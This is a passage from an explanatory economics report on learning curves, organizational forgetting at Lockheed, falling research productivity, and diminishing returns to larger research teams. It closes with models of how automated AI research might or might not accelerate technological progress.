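Production of the L-1011 varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell, and often couldn't get the same people back. The union contract magnified the disruption. Workers with seniority could move into better jobs that opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs, so a single change could lead to as many as ten people switching jobs. Benkard also considered other explanations. The strike at the end of 1977 doesn't fit, because labor per plane peaked in March 1980, long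 after the strike ended. Economies of scale don't fit either, because the hours kept rising after production had recovered.

Part of the increase came from a shorter version of the plane, which Lockheed introduced in 1978. Benkard estimates that the two versions shared about 70% of their production tasks. This is surprisingly low for two similar planes built in the same plants, and Benkard treats it as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

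Forgetting also affects the estimate of how fast Lockheed learned. Labor fell by 35 to 40% with each doubling of the experience the company still had, so b was between 0.62 and 0.74. Benkard points out that when production is smooth, the same data might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with some. The conventional b, which ignores forgetting, may therefore be too low for firms that forget, whereas an omitted time trend usually makes it too high.

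### Do other organizations forget?

Estimates of forgetting differ widely, even for the same shipyards. For the Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated in 1990 that only 3.2% of a yard's knowledge survived for a year, and that labor turnover explained little of the loss. Mishina finds this hard to interpret, since it isn't clear who had the knowledge or how they could lose it so quickly. Thompson reexamined the question in 2007 and found little or no forgetting. At the car plant, Levitt and colleagues estimate a loss of 3 to 7% a week, which would leave between 3 and 20% of the knowledge after 45 weeks. But their model fits the data hardly any better with forgetting than without it, so this is weak evidence of forgetting.

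The clearest case of an organization that kept what it learned is a factory making high-technology hardware components. Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) studied its weekly data from 2001 to 2011 in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*. They estimated that the share of knowledge retained from one week to the next was 1.001, with a standard error of 0.002. Because weekly losses compound, even an estimate this precise leaves room for some forgetting. A retention rate of 0.997 is within the usual margin of error and would mean losing about 14% in a year. Lockheed's loss of 39% a year is well outside that range.

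The two companies differed in ways that could explain this. The component maker's sales kept growing, so it was hiring while Lockheed was laying workers off. Aircraft assembly also depends heavily on manual work, and some of the tasks come up only rarely. Benkard thinks most of Lockheed's learning was held by its workers, so layoffs and job changes could destroy it. If so, how long knowledge lasts depends on where an organization keeps it, and manufacturers may have some control over that. But with so few cases, it is hard to be sure which difference mattered.

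The component factory was also better than the car plant at transferring knowledge between products. It made five generations of its main product, which had the same shape and use but increasingly advanced components, and it kept selling older generations after introducing new ones. The factory was more productive when it made several generations at once. Egelman and colleagues estimate that going from one generation to an equal mix of two raised weekly output by about 27%, with the same workforce and total experience. They attribute part of this to the rapid transfer of knowledge from older generations to newer ones.

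They found no significant transfer between the main product and the factory's other products, which varied widely in size and purpose. Making customized versions for particular buyers reduced productivity. Results elsewhere are mixed. In memory chips, Irwin and Klenow found statistically significant transfer in five of seven generations, but it was large enough to matter in only two. In a laboratory experiment by Schilling and colleagues, people learned faster by doing a series of related tasks than by repeating one task or doing unrelated ones.

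These findings qualify the idea that a firm can escape diminishing returns by moving to a new learning curve. If the new product is similar to the old one, much of the knowledge may transfer, and the variety itself may even help. The less similar the products are, the more the firm has to learn from scratch.

### What forgetting does to compounding

Forgetting makes it harder to keep improving even on a single product. At a constant rate of production, Benkard's equation implies that experience stops growing when it reaches

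monthly output ÷ (1 − δ)

which is 25 months' worth of output if δ is 0.96. Each month's production then only replaces what the company forgets. Without forgetting, the plant would never quite stop improving.

A firm that uses all its productivity gains to make more units improves more. The following figures are an original calculation that applies Benkard's rate of forgetting to such a firm, which starts with experience equal to one month's output.

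| b | Highest productivity at constant output, relative to the start | Highest productivity if the firm reinvests every gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.32 (80% curve) | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.62 (low end of Benkard's estimates) | 7.4 | about 200 |

The second row shows how much a higher exponent helps, even when it is below one. But productivity has a ceiling in both cases, because output grows more slowly than experience while the monthly loss is a fixed share of experience. When b is one, output keeps pace with the loss, and this firm's productivity grows exponentially, only a little more slowly than it would without forgetting. When b is above one, its growth accelerates. The threshold is therefore still one, but below it, productivity eventually stops improving, whereas without forgetting it would keep improving ever more slowly.

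## Is research becoming less productive?

Factory records seldom show how much research lay behind a falling cost, so they leave r, the return to research effort, uncertain. Economists have tried to measure it more directly by comparing how fast a technology improves with how many people are working to improve it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicine, listed companies and the American economy, and found research productivity falling almost everywhere. Computer chips are its best-known example, but they are also the case where the estimated r is far above one.

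### Counting researchers

The method starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers, so by definition it falls when the same growth takes more researchers. If 1,000 researchers once kept a technology improving by 2% a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

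Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. In those models, a fixed number of researchers keeps the economy growing at a fixed percentage rate forever, and hiring more of them raises that rate permanently. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption.

Most of their records give research spending rather than headcounts, so they divide spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of such people the budget could have hired. Correcting only for inflation would make a laboratory that kept the same staff for decades seem to do more research every year, because wages usually rise faster than prices. The spending measure also gives a highly paid scientist more weight than a junior one.

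Data on American manufacturers provide a check because they include the number of scientists as well as spending. According to slides on the study by Bui (2025), research productivity at these firms fell by 7.8% a year when measured against spending and by 6.0% a year when measured against the number of scientists.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues counted the researchers behind it by adding up research spending at Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other companies, using patents to separate chip research from the companies' other work. By 2014, the same doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year, or half every ten years.

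The study compared crop yields per acre with research spending on each crop. American yields have roughly doubled since 1960. Between 1969 and 2009, research on improving corn seed grew 23-fold while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, it fell 12-fold. On this wider measure, research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year, the only such case in the study.

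For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease, and measures research by the number of publications about it. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one year. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. However, research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may become easier to find before they become harder.

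These cases might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also examined listed American companies from 1980 to 2015, using growth in sales, stock market value or employment as a rough sign of new ideas. Among the 469 companies whose sales they could follow over three decades, research effort grew 3.8-fold on average and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, rising at only 12% of the companies. These figures leave out decades in which a company shrank, but including those decades with growth set to 1% still gives a 7.9-fold fall. A bigger problem is that sales growth is a poor measure of ideas. A company can gain sales by taking customers from a rival, and its growth may slow because it has saturated its market.

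If new technologies make up for the diminishing returns within each old one, as Griliches suggested for learning, research productivity across the whole economy should hold steady. Bloom and colleagues measured the economy's progress by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. Its growth slowed somewhat between the 1930s and the 2000s while the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold, so research productivity fell 41-fold. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. A follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, cited by the science and technology blog Nintil, applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

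### From falling productivity to r

How quickly research productivity falls each year depends on how fast the technology is advancing. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues use an equation from growth theory:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The fishing-out parameter, β, is the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology advances by 1%. Chips improve by about 35% a year, while research productivity in chips falls by about 7% a year, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year while technology advances by about 1.5%, so β is more than 3. The published estimate is 3.1, down from 3.4 in the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues.

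Rearranging the equation shows that each researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β. If A started from a low enough level, A^β is therefore proportional to cumulative research, R, and

A = R^(1/β), so r = 1/β

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the more general formula r = λ/β. The extra parameter, λ, is the return to simultaneous effort, which Davidson and Houlden call p. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one. A lower λ makes little difference to r when growth is steady, because it lowers the estimate of β in the same proportion.

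The table converts their estimates of β into r, using this report's own calculations. Medicine is omitted because its output is measured in years of life, not percentage growth.

| Case | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chips | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Whole economy | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Corn, seed research only | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
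| Corn, with crop protection | 5.3-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold | 3.8 | 0.26 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Listed firms, by sales | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Listed firms, by market value | 3.1-fold | 6.3-fold | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, by employment | 4.0-fold | 18-fold | 1.8 | 0.56 |

By coincidence, the economy's r of 0.32 equals the learning exponent of the aircraft planners' 80% curve. Some estimates for listed firms are above one and others below, but they use the weakest measure of progress.

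### The surprise about chips

Chips have the weakest diminishing returns in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. Every doubling of the transistors on a chip raised the research needed for the next 1% improvement by about 15% (2^0.2). In the economy as a whole, a doubling of productivity raises that requirement more than eightfold (2^3.1). Chip research productivity still fell faster because the industry went through more than twenty doublings in 43 years, while the economy has gone through fewer than two since the 1930s.

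Counting doublings gives the same r. From 1971 to 2014, the transistor count doubled about 21.5 times while annual research effort doubled a little over four times, a ratio of about five. This supports Yudkowsky's impression that Intel's computing power doubled in less time than its investment did. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept adding researchers because computers are useful in so many industries. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to justify the rising cost of each improvement.

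The estimate of five for r depends on which research is counted. With a narrower definition of chip research, effort grew only 8-fold and r is about 7. At Intel alone, effort grew 347-fold, which would make r about 2.6. But Intel was a new company in 1971 and could draw on other firms' work, so its own spending understates the research behind its first chips.

It also depends on the unit of progress. Counting the transistors along one side of a square chip, instead of the total, would give half as many doublings and an r of 2.6. Erdil and colleagues note that, more generally, it may be unclear whether to use a measure of progress, its logarithm or its exponential. Neither transistor count measures how much more research the better chips make possible, which is what matters for a feedback loop.

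These estimates may also leave out some research effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers can overlook better equipment and discoveries in neighboring fields. For example, chip designers use computers, and a dollar bought vastly more computing power in 2014 than in 1971. Dividing budgets by a wage misses that improvement. If we counted the extra computing power as research effort, r would be lower than five. But to bring r down to one, total effort would need to have grown by 35% a year instead of 7%.

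### Why would ideas get harder to find?

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. The equation with β describes this process, but it doesn't explain why β should be 0.2 for chips and 7.2 for corn. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that a suitable β can make the equation fit any field or period. That flexibility makes it risky to apply an estimate from one technology to another.

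In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones gave a different explanation, that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. Researchers can train for longer, which shortens their productive careers, or specialize more narrowly, which means they need larger teams to cover the same ground. Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and that research teams were growing.

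Longer training can explain only a small part of the decline. A researcher who retires at 65 and starts contributing at 30 instead of 25 loses an eighth of a career, whereas research productivity in the economy fell 41-fold. Narrow specialization and teamwork could reduce productivity much more, but their effects are harder to measure.

Some causes may have little to do with the supply of ideas. In slides from 2018, Bloom and colleagues list heavier regulation, research that firms do mainly to defend their market position, and changes in what researchers are trying to achieve. For example, chip companies might now care more about power consumption, and transistor counts wouldn't measure their progress on it.

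### New drugs

Research productivity has been falling for longer in pharmaceuticals than in most fields. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called the trend "Eroom's law", reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

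Several of their explanations are specific to medicine. A new drug has to improve on every older one, including effective drugs now sold as cheap generics. Scannell and colleagues compared this to a music industry in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records were free. Regulators also demanded more evidence of safety after each drug scandal and rarely relaxed the rules later. Scannell and colleagues also thought companies had spent too freely when profits were high and had relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target.

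Bloom and colleagues found a gentler decline between 1970 and 2015. Drug companies' research effort, measured as spending divided by wages, rose about 15-fold while annual approvals roughly tripled, so approvals per unit of effort fell about fivefold. Much of the difference from Scannell's figure comes from the shorter period and from adjusting spending for wages instead of prices.

The decline then stopped, at least for a while. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug center approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and an average of about 49 a year from 2020 to 2024. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Scannell and several coauthors reported that approvals per dollar had been rising since about 2010. They thought that better genetic evidence about which targets to pursue had helped, along with a shift toward rare diseases and others with few existing treatments. That shift means the rise in approvals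 overstates the improvement in health, because a drug for a few thousand patients counts as much as one for millions. Still, the 60-year decline reversed within a few years, so a shrinking supply of ideas can't have been its only cause.

### Is percentage growth the right benchmark?

Bloom and colleagues count a field as becoming less productive if the same number of researchers no longer produces the same *percentage* growth. One could instead ask whether they still produce the same absolute gain. An essay published by the OECD illustrates the difference with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from around 100 to around 150. Growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, so research productivity fell by a third when measured by percentage growth but was unchanged when measured by absolute gain.

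The choice affects r. If a constant number of researchers produces constant absolute gains, β in the equation is one, and so is r. Constant percentage growth would require a β of zero, which makes r infinite. A field can therefore fall far short of Bloom and colleagues' benchmark and still have an r above one, as chips do.

Corn's r in the table is only 0.14 or 0.22, which seems inconsistent with treating corn as a case of constant absolute gains. The difference comes from the choice of research measure. The essay counts all agricultural research, which barely grew, whereas Bloom and colleagues count research on corn, which grew many times over.

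Bloom and colleagues accept that their benchmark is partly a convention, and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But measuring absolute gains instead of percentage growth doesn't always remove the decline. Their figures for medicine use absolute gains, in years of life, and fall steeply. In the whole economy, productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so a 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher is about a 14-fold fall in absolute gains per researcher. For chips, absolute gains per researcher rose. Research productivity fell 18-fold, but the transistor count rose about three-million-fold, so each researcher was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971.

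Errors in measuring growth would have to be enormous to overturn the finding that research productivity is falling. Bui explains that the number of researchers typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so if research productivity were constant, growth rates would double equally often. A technology that improved by 2% a year in 1970 would have been improving by about 16% a year by 2010. Failing to measure a constant percentage point of growth would be far too small an error to explain the gap between that rate and measured growth.

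### Are ideas scarcer, or do they produce less growth?

Bloom and colleagues compare research with growth and infer what has happened to ideas. Fort and colleagues use patents to represent ideas, so they can examine separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Their data cover every private American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021, and show the same familiar puzzle: research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat.

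However, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose, as did two measures that adjust for quality, one based on citations from other firms and the other on breakthrough patents. A firm that doubled its research spending in the late 1970s went on to get about 20% more patents. By the mid-2010s, a firm that did the same got about 39% more. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the most recent years. But the growth that patents don't explain declined, particularly after 2002.

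Earlier researchers saw something different partly because of which firms they studied. The raw number of patents per research dollar did fall among listed companies. But those companies' share of American patents dropped from 63% to 55%, and innovation moved out of manufacturing, whose share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% by the 2010s.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge. Many important ideas are never patented, and those might be the ones getting scarcer. Firms may also be filing more patents for the same amount of invention, but that should have weakened the link between patents and growth. Or firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, which would appear in the data as a decline in growth from other sources, even though it concerns ideas.

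The results conflict less than the two titles suggest, because the studies define research productivity differently. Suppose every researcher always produces the same number of patents per year. The stock of patents then grows in proportion to cumulative research, so r for patents is one, although a fixed staff adds a smaller percentage to the stock each year. The economy's r is that one multiplied by the number of times productivity doubles when the stock of patents doubles. If that number is a constant one-third, the economy's r is also a third, which is about what Bloom and colleagues estimated, even though neither number has fallen over time. Fort and colleagues' evidence thus counts against the explanation that researchers have become worse at producing ideas, but it doesn't show that r is near one.

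The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if the problem is lower gains per researcher, a large supply of artificial researchers could revive economic growth. If the obstacle lies elsewhere, adding researchers will help less. (Goldschlag, one of Fort's coauthors, works at the group.)

### Are the added researchers less able?

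As research expands, it may have to recruit people with less talent for it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, modeled how workers choose between research and other jobs, and estimated the model from earnings data. They concluded that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially and that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity. The effect lasts only while research takes a growing share of the workforce.

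Bloom and colleagues partly address this in their 2018 slides by arguing that measuring research by spending already adjusts for talent. If less able researchers earn less, the same budget hires more of them but counts as the same amount of research. Erdil and colleagues doubt that wages fully correct for differences in talent, since the next person a laboratory hires may be less productive than its average researcher.

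A fall in researchers' ability is unlikely to be enough on its own to bring the economy's r up to one. For that, effective research must have grown no faster than productivity, which means about threefold since the 1930s instead of 23-fold. The average researcher would now have to be only about an eighth as able as in the 1930s, even after accounting for any differences in ability that wages already capture. A smaller fall in ability would raise r by less, but the estimate of 0.32 would still understate the returns to adding researchers of constant quality.

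### Does the number of researchers explain the growth?

All these estimates of r assume that the researchers in the data produced the progress in the data. Erdil and colleagues tested this for the American economy, using Bloom and colleagues' annual figures from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. They then fitted a version of the equation that allows for random yearly variation and got about 0.25. Assuming that more research never slows progress, the standard error is 0.056, which puts r for the economy clearly below one.

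Without it, Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on growth. Research and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974, much as experience and time do on a factory's learning curve. So 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

Hardly anyone believes that research has no effect on productivity, so the result suggests that the data are uninformative more than that λ is actually zero. But it does not rule out a different measure of research, with a different growth rate and therefore a different r. Bloom and colleagues had trouble finding good measures. They considered studying the price of light, which fell enormously over two centuries, but gave up because they couldn't count all the research that contributed to the decline,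 from electric generators to LEDs. They also dropped solar panels and genome sequencing because they couldn't find a suitable measure of research. Both technologies improved very quickly, so the published cases may leave out some of the fields with the highest returns.

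## Do research organizations get less from each added researcher?

Doubling the number of people who work on a technology may not double the pace of progress, even before the easy ideas have had time to run out. Some of the newcomers will repeat other people's experiments, wait for the same equipment or take on less promising projects. The return to simultaneous effort, λ, measures how much this matters. It is the exponent on the number of researchers in the growth equation:

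growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

When λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers double the pace, since the square root of four is two. A project that would take 100 people four years would take 400 people two years, so the total labor would double from 400 to 800 person-years.

| λ | Pace after doubling the researchers | Researchers needed to double the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 times | 2 times as many |
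| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 32 times |

Davidson and Houlden use a value of 0.3 for λ. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined published estimates in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Erdil and colleagues found that national data are a poor guide to λ because research and productivity rise together over time.

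Comparing organizations of different sizes in the same period avoids that problem, since they can all draw on the same published knowledge. But good researchers and good projects attract staff and money, so a large laboratory may have grown because it was already productive.

### Why big firms get fewer innovations per dollar

Within an industry, research productivity tends to fall as firms get larger, yet large firms do more research. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, showed that both patterns could arise even if size is an advantage in research. A large firm can spread the cost of an improvement over more output.

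Clancy's *Big firms have different incentives* illustrates this with a process that saves $1 per car. The process is worth $10,000 to a company that expects to sell 10,000 cars and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million. Suppose both companies could pursue the same three projects, each saving $1 per car, at costs of $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. The small company pursues only the cheapest. The large one pursues all three and pays an average of $185,000 per innovation, 37 times as much. But it saves $5.40 per dollar of research, while the small company saves $2.

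In this example the large company is no worse at research, and could also have had one innovation for $5,000 if it had stopped there. Fewer innovations per dollar are therefore weak evidence that large organizations waste effort. They do suggest that λ could be below one even with good coordination, because when more people work at once, some of them have to work on less promising projects.

The fall in productivity may also be partly a measurement error. Clancy points out that big firms have more reason to improve their production processes, which outsiders rarely see, and that small firms may underreport their research spending. Knott and Vieregger tested whether mismeasurement explains the fall in *Reconciling the Firm Size and Innovation Puzzle*, using American data for 2008 to 2011. According to ITIF (2016), a technology policy think tank, they estimated that 10% more revenue goes with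 0.14% higher research productivity. At that rate, a firm with twice the revenue gets about 1% more from each research dollar, which is close to no effect. But because firms with productive research tend to grow, size could still reduce productivity without the estimate showing it.

### Laboratories

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked the heads of British biology laboratories how many people worked for them and counted the papers each head had published over five years. The 398 groups analyzed had 1 to 31 members and averaged 7.3 members and 22 papers. The number of papers rose in proportion to group size raised to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 1.5 times as many.

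That looks like a λ of 0.57, but Cook and colleagues found a different explanation. A straight line fitted the data as well as a curve did:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the head)

On this line, each added member brings about two more papers, whatever the group's size. A group of four (a head and three staff) publishes about 16 papers, and a group of eight publishes about 23, or about 1.5 times as many. Output per person falls because the larger group still has only one head, who seems to account for much more of the output than any other member. Two separate groups of four would publish about 32 papers.

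Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on how we measure the input. Cook and colleagues calculated that if a typical group member cost a fifth as much as a group head, output would rise in proportion to spending. They thought members cost more than that in Britain, and recommended funding more heads with small groups.

The estimate has errors in both directions. Able laboratory heads win more grants and attract better students, so adding people to an average laboratory might help less than the estimate implies. But the researchers knew each group's size on only one day, and random errors in size make the measured slope too shallow. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in papers. The study also can't detect duplication between laboratories, so if two groups published the same result, it would count both papers, whereas λ for the whole field should count the result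 once.

Other studies of laboratories have reached conflicting conclusions. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, tallied them. Excluding papers that reached more than one overall verdict, the review found 12 on research teams. Three reported increasing returns to size, three diminishing returns, three constant returns and two a best size in the middle, and one was unclear. For whole universities and institutes, nine of 13 papers reported increasing returns. A tally gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, but this one offers little support for a general rule that bigger research organizations get less from each person. Universities might gain from sharing libraries and expensive instruments even if their teams don't gain from growing.

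### Do small teams have the more original ideas?

Counting papers ignores what is in them. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used citations to judge how original a piece of work was, for more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Their disruption index is

(N_F − N_B) ÷ (N_F + N_B + N_R)

where N_F is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. A paper that replaces earlier work in later citations scores close to 1, and one that others always cite along with its predecessors scores close to −1.

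The preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) reports that disruption was lower in teams of fifty than in teams of one, by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. To check whether this was because different kinds of people chose small teams, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for the papers' content, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained.

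The finding is now in serious doubt because larger teams cite more references. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of the paper's sources, which lowers its disruption score however original it is. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) analyzed 47 million papers and reproduced the original pattern. When they randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had reference lists like those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size.

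Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had defended the original result against a similar criticism in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. Holding reference counts and citations constant in a regression, they found that larger teams looked more disruptive over five years but less disruptive over ten or more, because small teams' work takes longer to attract attention. That explanation doesn't fit Huang and Xie's result, because after the deletions, disruption rose with team size over every period from two to thirty years.

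Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the scores. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. On the new index, a randomly chosen celebrated paper, such as an award winner, outscores an ordinary one 94 to 98% of the time, depending on the list of celebrated papers. On the old index, the range is 26 to 79%. This test is not fully independent of citation counts, because a paper with far more citations than its references usually scores high on the new index, and both celebrated papers and large teams' papers tend to collect many citations.

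Neither side's result gives a value for λ, because the index measures a single paper and doesn't account for how many people worked on it. Nobel-winning papers average 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. Larger teams might well write better papers and still produce fewer breakthroughs per scientist.

### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about managing software projects, Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only for work that workers can divide up without talking to each other, such as picking cotton. Some tasks, like pregnancy, have to happen in sequence, so adding people doesn't shorten them. Other tasks can be divided, but every new worker needs training, and the number of pairs who may have to coordinate among n workers is n(n − 1) ÷ 2, which is 3 for three people and 45 for ten.

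In Brooks's example, a manager gives three people four months to do a job that would take one person 12 months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. With one month left, the five people have at least seven person-months of work to do. They also have to divide the job again and do more testing, so Brooks concluded that they would finish no sooner than the original three would have alone. This reasoning led to Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

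Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, and the example depends on a guess. The original three people would finish at the end of the fifth month. By then, the team of five could do ten person-months of work after the training, so the extra people would delay the project only if dividing the job again and testing it took more than three person-months. The law also concerns people who join late. Training them slows the team temporarily, whereas λ should reflect how a larger team performs once everyone knows the work.

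Public code repositories let researchers study teams over longer periods. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) used 201 open-source projects on GitHub, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people, to estimate that doubling a team lowers output per member by 22 to 30%. Total output therefore rises to between 1.40 and 1.56 times its former level, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.49 to 0.64. By coincidence, this range includes the 0.57 for British laboratories.

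Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that output in open-source projects grows more than proportionally with the number of contributors. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of projects. According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), Murić and colleagues studied projects with fewer than 20 contributors and also found more than proportional growth, but the effect weakened above ten contributors. Gote and colleagues also saw some sign that people were most productive in teams of 7 or 19, depending on the measure, but this pattern disappeared when they controlled for how team members worked together.

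That control complicates the estimate of 22 to 30%, because the estimate compares teams whose members edit code from the same number of colleagues. In practice, members of bigger teams edit more people's code, and people who do that tend to be more productive. The estimate depends even more on the definition of a team. Gote and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed code within a 42-week period, and in many open-source projects a small core writes most of the code. A popular project attracts hundreds of people who each fix one bug, and they lower the average output per person without making anyone else less productive.

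Even the software that extracts the data can affect the answer. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated three studies of software development with four different extraction tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the third study's conclusion depended on the tool.

### Is there a limit to how many researchers can help?

All these estimates express the return to size as a constant exponent, λ. If λ stays at 0.5 however many people join, a factory that takes a year to double its productivity could do so in ten minutes with about 2.8 billion times as many engineers. The economist Phil Trammell, of the research group Epoch AI, thinks such extrapolations are implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), he argues that no number of today's engineers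 with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell starts from a difference between production and research. A company that doubles all its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by duplicating what it already does. A second research team that does the same work as the first adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". Examples would be an accurate simulator of a factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

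In this model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. At any given time there is a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful, but better technology can raise it. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from historical records or from comparing laboratories with 4 and 8 members. Automation could make the ceiling the tighter limit by adding researchers far faster than any organization has ever hired them.

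What happens after automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the ceiling doesn't get in the way and the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

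An original calculation, much simpler than a full model, shows the difference. Suppose r is 2, AI systems do all the research, and effort above the ceiling is wasted. If the ceiling doubles c times whenever capability doubles, where c is at most one, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − c) times as long as the one before.

| Doublings of the ceiling per doubling of capability (c) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Result |
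| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or more | 0.71 | Acceleration, as without a ceiling |
| 0.75 | 0.84 | Slower acceleration |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | Exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | Growth slows |

A ceiling therefore differs from a low but constant λ, which leaves the threshold at r = 1. With a ceiling, progress may fail to accelerate even when r is 2, so an r above 1 is no longer sufficient in Trammell's model. It is still necessary, because software that has improved more slowly than the effort behind it won't explode on fixed inputs.

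Brooks's two obstacles, sequence and communication, both have counterparts in AI research. Some of the computations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. A laboratory also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and a device that stored them all would be too big for light to cross within the age of the universe.

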